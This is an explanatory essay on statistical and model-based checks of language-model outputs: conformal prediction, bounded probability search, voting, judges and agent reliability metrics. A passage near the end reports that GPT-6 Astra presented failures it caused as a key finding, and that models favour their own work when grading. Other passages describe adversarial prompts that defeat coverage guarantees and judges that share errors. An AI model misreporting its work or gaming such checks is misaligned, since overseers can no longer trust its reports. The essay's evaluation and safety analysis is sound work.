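An ordinary test samples one of the many replies a model could give to a prompt. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can instead add up the probabilities of the replies. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool that does this, following only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a fixed length. The tool calculates exactly how likely those continuations are to contain biased wording, for example, but leaves the others unexamined. If it keeps 90% of the probability at each step, the continuations it follows hold only 35% of the total after ten tokens.

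*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that also accounts for replies it has not finished examining. The program repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply, looks up the probabilities of the next token, and runs a fixed check on each completed reply. Suppose replies that pass the check hold 62% of the probability, replies that fail hold 12%, and unfinished replies hold 26%. The true probability of a passing reply must then lie between 62% and 88%, however the unfinished replies would have ended. Bounds calculated this way hold no matter when the search stops.

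Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a passing reply is certainly below 90%, and safe if it is certainly at least 90%. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a whole distribution, they combined ordinary requests with hostile system prompts and drew 300 combinations at random for each task. They then used a standard formula for proportions to calculate a confidence interval for that share from the number of risky prompts in the sample.

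In a test of Qwen3-4B for toxic text, 54 of the 300 prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 14% of the distribution is risky. Another 142 prompts were safe, and the same formula shows that at least about 42% of the distribution is safe. The risky share is therefore between 14% and 58%. This range is wide mainly because the search left 104 prompts undecided. On a privacy task, for each of the five models tested, at least 42% of the hostile prompts were risky, meaning they gave the model more than a one-in-ten chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection.

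A "safe" prompt in this sense can still produce a bad reply one time in ten, which is far too often for the airline. The experiments limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required grows quickly with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so customers of a closed model generally cannot use it. It still clearly improves on sampling. On the toxicity task, it certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget.

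### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far estimate how often a single answer is wrong. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers, large enough to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses in advance.

Suppose the airline's agent has to decide which fare rule applies to a question, and the model gives each rule a probability. A policy expert has labelled 99 past questions with the correct rule, and the airline will accept an error rate of 10%.

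1. For each of the 99 questions, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct rule. A high score means that the model gave the correct rule little probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, return every rule whose score is at most 0.85, which means every rule with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns a probability of 55% to the bereavement rule, 30% to the open-return rule, 10% to the medical rule and 5% to the general rule, the set contains the first two. If it assigns 97% to one rule, the set contains only that rule. The agent could ask the customer for more detail in the first case and answer directly in the second.

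The 10% target relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 99 old questions and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, ignoring ties. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 of the old scores are below it, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest old score, and the set contains the correct rule. This happens with probability 90/100.

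The argument holds even if the model is bad. A model that assigns probabilities at random would also reach 90%, but its sets would be too large to be useful. The number of labelled examples does matter. With 99 of them, the airline can guarantee an error rate below 1% only by replying with the full list of rules, because it would otherwise need the 100th smallest of 99 scores.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one airline might get 87% and another 93%. More labelled examples reduce this variation.

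### What an average can hide

Coverage of 90% overall is compatible with much lower coverage for some customers. Suppose a tenth of the questions concern unusual situations, such as a death abroad. If the sets contain the right rule for 94% of ordinary questions but only 54% of unusual ones, the average is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%.

The airline can prevent this for groups it names in advance by calculating a separate threshold for each group from that group's labelled questions. Each group then gets its own 90% guarantee. But each group needs enough labelled questions. With only eight, the smallest possible error target is 1/9, or about 11%, so a 10% target is impossible.

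90% coverage for every individual question would be better still. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. To see why, imagine two airlines that are identical except that, for one question that appears nowhere in the calibration data, rule A is correct at one airline and rule B at the other. Their calibration data look the same, so the method must treat the question the same way at both. To guarantee 90% coverage at each airline, it must include each of the two rules at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other rule, so the method must nearly always return almost the whole list.

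Assuming that similar questions have similar answers would break this deadlock, because the calibration data would then be informative about new questions. But the guarantee would depend on that assumption, which is most likely to be false for a customer with an unusual case.

### Removing doubtful claims from a reply

A list of possible fare rules is short, but nobody can list every possible paragraph. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to apply conformal prediction to free text without such a list. They treat a statement as standing for the set of all statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for every town and farm in Kentucky where he might have been born. Making a reply less specific therefore enlarges the set, just as a higher threshold does for fare rules. In practice, the method deletes doubtful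 claims:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims.
2. The model writes five more replies to the same question. A claim's score is the number of these replies that also contain it.
3. For each calibration question, people mark the claims as true or false. The method then finds the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims. If a false claim appeared in three of the five extra replies, for example, the cutoff has to be above three.
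4. The method sorts these cutoffs, takes the one at the required rank, as before, and deletes every claim in a new reply that scores below it.

With a 10% error target, at least 90% of the filtered replies will contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, only about a quarter of the original replies were free of false claims. The method raised this to 80% by deleting around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of replies without false claims by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth of the claims produced a similar improvement.

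The guarantee covers only the claims that the filter leaves in the reply. Suppose the agent writes that a customer can get the reduced fare, and then that she must apply before she travels. If the filter removes only the second claim because it falls below the cutoff, what she reads is true, but she may apply too late and be refused the refund. An empty reply also counts as free of errors.

#### Later versions

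Deleting claims one at a time works badly for reasoning, since removing the second step of an argument leaves the third without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which, so that the remaining steps still follow from one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes the true dependencies are available, which may not be the case in practice. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a function to estimate the uncertainty of a whole graph, and reports coverage close to the target at every level tested.

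Noh and colleagues address a different weakness in the original method. Each calibration question's cutoff depends on its highest-scoring false claim, so a few confident mistakes can raise the threshold for every question and cause many true claims to be removed. Their version uses several language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It then keeps claims in order, starting with the most probable, as long as the product of their probabilities doesn't fall below a cutoff. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 and a cutoff of 0.85, it keeps the first two claims because their product is 0.93, and drops the third because including it would lower the product to 0.84. The published method also adds a random choice at the boundary. It sets a separate cutoff for each group, such as each type of medical question. Noh and colleagues report that it keeps substantially more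 true claims than earlier methods at the same target.

All these guarantees depend on who decides which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a language-inference model to check them. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) relies on a verifier's labels and tests targets of 90% and 95% on just 60 questions. In such cases, the guarantee is that the labeller would accept every remaining claim, so the labeller is part of the trusted base.

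#### How useful the filtered replies are

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the method on systems that give the model reference documents along with the question. They counted how many replies had any content left after filtering, and how many had enough left to answer the question. At high targets, many replies were empty or nearly so, which is the statistical version of the problem with sound checks that are not permissive.

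They also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. As the share of false claims rose, the proportion of error-free replies fell sharply below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought it back up, but only if the user of the method, such as the airline, had guessed their frequency about right or too high. With 25% false claims in use but only 10% in the calibration data, the proportion of error-free replies was still far below the target. Even with a correct guess, the stricter cutoff left many more replies empty.

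They also found that small models trained to judge whether a document supports a claim matched much larger language models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation. So a company that wants more useful replies might do better to choose a scorer for its accuracy rather than its size.

### When conditions change after the test

The main objection to statistical guarantees is that conditions change after the test. Customers ask about new things, the airline changes its software, and some people look for ways to cheat. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability varies greatly between users, and that nobody could predict its failure rate in one environment from tests in another.

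#### A different mix of questions

In the earlier example, the sets contained the right rule for 94% of ordinary questions and 54% of unusual ones. If an airline strike raises the share of unusual questions from 10% to 30%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82%, even though the model has not changed.

Reweighting the calibration questions can repair this. Unusual questions are now three times as common, so the airline counts each unusual calibration question three times and each ordinary one 0.78 times. It then takes the quantile of the weighted scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. This works if the airline knows how the mix of questions has changed, has calibration examples of every kind that now occurs, and can assume that the model still scores each kind as before.

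#### A different scoring of the same questions

That last assumption can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied temperature and quantization, two settings that operators often change. Quantization stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. On one multiple-choice test, eight small models covered 90% of right answers when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When the settings differed, coverage fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case.

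For example, if two rules have scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. With a threshold of 15%, the set includes the second rule at temperature 1 but not at 0.5. Reweighting the questions cannot fix this, because the questions are the same at both temperatures.

Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for every combination of settings that might occur and using the highest threshold. The guarantee then holds for each combination on the list, but the sets are larger. This is a sensible precaution for an operator who knows the possible settings, but there is no such list of an attacker's methods.

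#### Adversaries

An attacker can choose the cases where a system is weakest. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated open models on questions the models answered alone, then showed them invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In a group of questions where the combined models had been least confident but usually still covered the right answer, it fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could pick out the least certain 10% of questions and cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell by only four percentage points.

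The 3/n bound has the same weakness, because someone who has found a phrase that produces an improper refund can use it every time.

#### Recalibrating during use

The airline can adjust the threshold as results come in, without predicting how conditions will change. Suppose it raises the threshold by 0.009 whenever the set misses the right rule and lowers it by 0.001 whenever it doesn't. One miss then balances nine successes, which gives an error rate of 10%.

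This works for any sequence of questions, even one an adversary has chosen. If M of N answers are misses, the threshold has moved by 0.009 × M − 0.001 × (N − M) in total, which equals 0.01 × M − 0.001 × N. It can't move by much more than 1 in either direction. A threshold of 1 includes every rule, so there are no misses to raise it further. A threshold below 0 includes no rules, so every answer is a miss and raises it. Dividing the total by 0.01 × N shows that the share of misses, M/N, stays within about 100/N of 10%. After 10,000 answers, it is within about one percentage point.

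This guarantee does not assume exchangeability, but it requires someone to establish the right answer soon after each reply, and the airline may learn of a mistake only when a customer complains weeks later. The guarantee also holds only on average over time, so the airline could meet the 10% target while failing most of the customers who wrote during one week, or most of those whom an attacker singled out.

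#### Repeating the tests

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat test results as evidence that can go out of date. They say that a claim about reliability must name the system's exact configuration, and that the operator should record every change to the prompt, policy, model or tools and retest whatever it may affect. They also recommend continuous monitoring between changes, with conditions set in advance that trigger new tests.

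Repeated audits are the most practical of these replies for the airline, because they need labels only for a sample of conversations and make no assumption about how the traffic has changed since the last audit. Each audit covers only the traffic it samples, so it can't rule out a problem that starts the next day. The airline should also expect up to one wrong bound if it runs 20 audits and each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds are right, it can allow each a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the bound after an audit with no failures from 3/n to 6/n. With 10,000 tests and no failures, each audit would then support a failure rate below 0.06%.

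## Using models to check models

A statistical guarantee requires answers that experts have labelled right or wrong, and an airline with a million conversations a day can pay to have only a tiny share of them labelled. Many companies therefore use a second language model to check the first. Unlike a mechanical check, the second model doesn't follow a fixed procedure that people can inspect. Its value depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes them on the same replies as the first model.

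There are three common ways to use a model as a checker, each with its own assumption:

- A judge is a model that reads a finished reply and grades it. The grade is useful if the judge passes right replies more often than wrong ones.
- Voting means putting the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and taking the most common answer. This works if, on nearly every question, the voters are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
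- Resampling means drawing new answers until a checker passes one. This works if the model sometimes gives the right answer and the checker almost never passes a wrong one.

### What a vote can remove

Suppose three models check each of the agent's replies, each gives the wrong verdict on 10% of them, and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, all three models are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% of replies and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, so the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If the three models always err on the same replies, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single model, even though the airline pays for three.

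Real checkers share some errors but not all. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of replies, with half of those errors on the same 5% of replies and the rest independent. Their majority vote is then wrong on about 5.8% of replies. Adding more checkers with the same overlap cannot bring that below 5%, whereas the majority of nine fully independent checkers would be wrong on less than 0.1%.

Taking the majority answer from repeated samples of one model has a similar weakness. If the agent gives the right claims deadline 40% of the time and the same wrong deadline 60% of the time, a majority of three replies is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, with enough samples, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, produced at least one right answer on 98% of the problems in a mathematics set. Its most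 common answer was right on only about 43%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a vote decides the output. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of three versions. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

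Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that each read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

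Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some parts of the task were hard for everyone. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when a computer rounds. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

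The experiment covered one task, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be much less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the technique attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson object that these critics misdescribed the experiment. The question matters again because programs now take little effort to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using language models to produce many versions from one specification.

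Disagreement between two versions can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, which runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ too much. The airline could send a reply to its staff whenever two checkers disagree about it. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of replies and are both wrong on 1%. But if their errors always coincide, they never disagree, and the alarm misses their wrong verdicts on 10% of replies.

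### Errors that language models share

A model from a different company may not be an independent checker, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

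Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An airline that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less independence than it expects. (The models are old by now, and nobody should assume that the exact percentages hold for current ones.)

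Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so the 60% does not show how often two models fail on the same question. Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B each failed more than 95% of the time on the same 38 of 128 mathematics problems. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any of 175 submitted systems. Some of that benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, though, so not all 26 are shared failures of the models.

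#### What this does to judges

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. For example, if the airline's judge has learned the false rule that customers can claim a bereavement fare within 90 days after travel, it will mark an agent right for repeating that rule and mark a better agent wrong for quoting the actual policy.

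Adding judges helps only in some subjects. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, using data that other researchers released in 2025. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, and the majority verdict across calls was final.

| | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers passed, MATH-500 | 50.7% | 53.4% |

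The extra calls passed more wrong answers as well as more right ones, because at least six of the eight judges accepted each of a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls passed a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

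Iyengar proves a rule that covers both results. For a given question with many candidate answers, extra calls make the accepted answers less reliable exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On MATH-500 as a whole, the factors were 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones.

### Trying again until something passes

Resampling can seem foolproof, since a model that is right only occasionally will produce a right answer eventually. The trouble is that a wrong answer may pass first. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the model gets a certain question right 1% of the time. Of 10,000 answers:

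- 100 are right, and all of them pass.
- 9,900 are wrong, and 2,475 of them pass.
- So 2,475 of the 2,575 accepted answers, or 96%, are wrong.

More computing power doesn't help, because every accepted answer has the same 96% chance of being wrong, whether it came first or thousandth. For 95% of accepted answers to this question to be right, the checker would have to pass no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Resampling works so well with a proof checker because a sound check passes no wrong answers.

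*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this limit for models writing short programs. A benchmark's ordinary tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs were correct. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

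Stroebl and colleagues also found that trying again can do harm, because the questions that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same checker as before. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 77% are right. By then most of the easy questions are finished, so only 29% of the answers that pass on the second attempt are right, and 7% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after one attempt and hand the remaining questions to a person. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the model was weak and errors were very harmful.

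#### Findings since 2024

Iyengar's later work confirms the limit and adds an exact formula for it. It also confirms that a stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests, which at first seems to contradict the poor results of weak models. On one benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

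The two findings fit together because a strong model gives few wrong answers. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, 69% of its accepted answers are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, 97% of its accepted answers are right. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, though. Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each model removed the effect when the checker gave a score instead of a pass or fail.

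A checker that rejects right answers can also make a system worse. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent with one attempt at each task solved 32.5% of them. When a model judge filtered those attempts at a fixed pass mark, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct solutions and the agent could not try again. Iyengar proposes labeling a small sample first and using it to choose how many answers to draw and how strictly to check them. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

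### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from a puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time should expect about a thousand errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the whole sequence without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model. Their method works as follows:

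1. Make a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the reply must give the next move and the resulting position.
2. Discard any reply that is too long or has the wrong format.
3. Keep drawing replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Only exact matches count as the same answer.

If each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

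pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999, the chance of choosing the wrong move with a lead of two votes is about one in a million, so an error is likely somewhere in the sequence. A lead of three lowers the chance to about one in a billion per move, or roughly 0.1% for the whole puzzle.

This calculation holds only if errors do not cluster on particular moves. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong both times. But when they repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Even in the successful run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. If a single position among the million had led the model to the same wrong move more than half the time, the vote would probably have chosen that move.

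Splitting the task into single moves made the voting possible, because two answers to "what is the next move?" usually match exactly. Two complete solutions would almost never match, and neither would be right. The prompt also supplied a strategy, so the model didn't have to find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test how reliably models carry out instructions.

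The airline could use this method to process a long list of refund claims, with one model call to find the date of travel, another to find the fare paid, and so on. It would be much less useful for advising a grieving customer, because that task has no agreed sequence of small steps and no two replies match word for word.

### Model judges against human experts

Mathematics problems have answer keys, but for most office work the only standard is an expert's opinion. Models' judgments can differ from the expert's, as happened with the annotator of the summaries in *Averaging Bias* and the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro.

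Judging is even harder when a model's own work is among the candidates. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research and office work, with people grading the output by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let them choose between the two would risk discarding the better version.

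A model may overlook its own mistakes out of favouritism, or because it still lacks whatever it needed to avoid them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If asked to review its own report, it might well have interpreted the failures the same way.

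Better models may not fix this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. The bias varies in strength. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters grade the same stories. The judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly, but a judge's character did affect the scores it gave.

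### What a judge's pass is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much evidence a judge adds. A pass multiplies the odds that a reply is right by

(share of right replies that the judge passes) / (share of wrong replies that the judge passes).

For a single call to the judges on MATH-500, this ratio is 93.1 / 50.7, or about 1.8. If 80% of the agent's replies are right, the odds that a reply is right are 4 to 1. A pass from one such judge raises the odds to about 7.3 to 1, so 88% of the passed replies are right. A pass from a second judge with independent errors would raise this share to 93%. A pass from the majority of nine calls leaves it at 88%, because those judges shared so many errors.

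The ratio can vary widely between questions. A judge that has learned the false 90-day rule passes replies that repeat it and blocks replies that quote the real policy. The ratio for this question is below 1, so a pass is evidence that the reply is wrong. A second judge that learned the same rule would only make the airline more confident in the mistake.

A judge is more likely to add evidence if it has information that the agent lacked, such as the current policy document or the customer's booking record. It is also more likely to help if its task is easier than the agent's. For example, comparing a deadline in a reply with the deadline in a clause takes less skill than working out which clause applies. If the judge is switched to another company's model but still uses the same outdated document, the most likely source of error remains.

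The airline needs replies that people have labelled to measure the ratio, just as it does to audit a model's stated confidence. It should measure the ratio separately for each important kind of question. On GPQA, the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and a forecast based on their average rates was about twice the real benefit of extra calls. The airline also has to measure the ratio again whenever it changes the agent, because a new model's wrong replies may pass the same judge more often.

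## Why a more reliable system need not be a safe one

Voting, judging and retesting can make the airline's agent fail less often. They don't determine how much damage it does when it fails, or whether it does damage while working as its designers specified.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its specified task under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from the system in use, whether or not it does its task. Engineers usually express reliability as a number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical definition as the probability that a system will do its intended job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. A system can be highly reliable by this definition and still cause harm if the intended job was the wrong one.

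### A correct landing program and a faulty signal

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in December 1999, probably without any part having failed beforehand. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, discusses the case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as legs of this kind normally do. Under the software's requirements, such a signal meant that the lander was on the ground, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up.

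The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson traces the accident to the design of the whole system, because the designers had not considered how the two parts would interact. The same software would probably have crashed every lander with the same legs, so it was consistent, but it was not safe. (No data from the descent reached Earth, so the investigators had to infer the cause.)

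A railway signal, by contrast, can be unreliable but safe. Engineers design signals so that a broken wire or a power cut turns them red. A signal with bad wiring might fail ten times a day, but each failure would stop trains. The airline could similarly design its agent to hand the conversation to a member of staff whenever it cannot open the booking record. Even if this happened in a third of conversations, no customer would get a wrong answer because the agent couldn't open the record.

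Stopping is harmless only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a bereaved customer's right to a refund ends when she travels. If the agent hands her case to staff who take a week to reply, she may lose $380 even though the agent did nothing wrong. A safe handover would have to record when she made her request and treat that as the time of her claim.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

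Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, wanted to measure reliability separately. They compared standards from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries, found four concerns that recur in them, and defined twelve metrics for agents:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
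| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much time, money and computation vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
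| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and field names that preserve meaning |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy after someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The first two predictability metrics in one number |
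| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How bad the violations are, in tasks that have any |

Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always issues the same wrong refund therefore gets a perfect consistency score. This is deliberate, because failures already lower the accuracy score. Consistent failures are also easier to find and guard against.

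The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They used 26 of its airline tasks, such as refunds and cancellations, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

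Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded each request in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

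#### What the scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes overall scores for the 15 agents. The least accurate agent scores 16.7% on accuracy and 0.69 on reliability, while the most accurate scores 80.0% and 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

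The overall score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and these behaved very differently:

| Score | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Robustness was already close to its maximum, so it had little room to improve. About four-fifths of the difference comes from predictability, which the researchers measure with the Brier score. They calculate it as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This score depends partly on accuracy. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, (c − y)² is 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, so its score equals its accuracy. Some of the apparent gain in reliability is therefore probably just a gain in accuracy, which strengthens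 the conclusion of Rabanser and colleagues.

Consistency hardly improved. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Most agents performed well when tools broke, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. For the airline, "cancel my trip" and "I no longer want to fly" could therefore lead to different outcomes for customers with the same booking.

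### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because harm comes from rare events, which an average can hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, and commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks. If that share rises to 10%, its safety score falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The average of all four scores would fall by only about 0.02, and a rise in consistency from 0.80 to 0.89 would offset it.

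In the published scores, two agents both have a reliability of 0.76, but one broke a rule in 3% of its tasks and the other in 16%. The more reliable agents generally broke fewer rules in these tests, but a buyer who looked only at the reliability score would miss the difference between these two. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as a wrong charge or refund.

The separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is

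1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. If the minor violation is a $5 error in a credit and the serious one is a deleted customer database, no airline would be indifferent between these agents. The scale makes the second violation only four times as bad as the first. The categories are also lenient. The judge's instructions describe exposed personal data as "high" severity, but the formula counts most violations at that level as medium.

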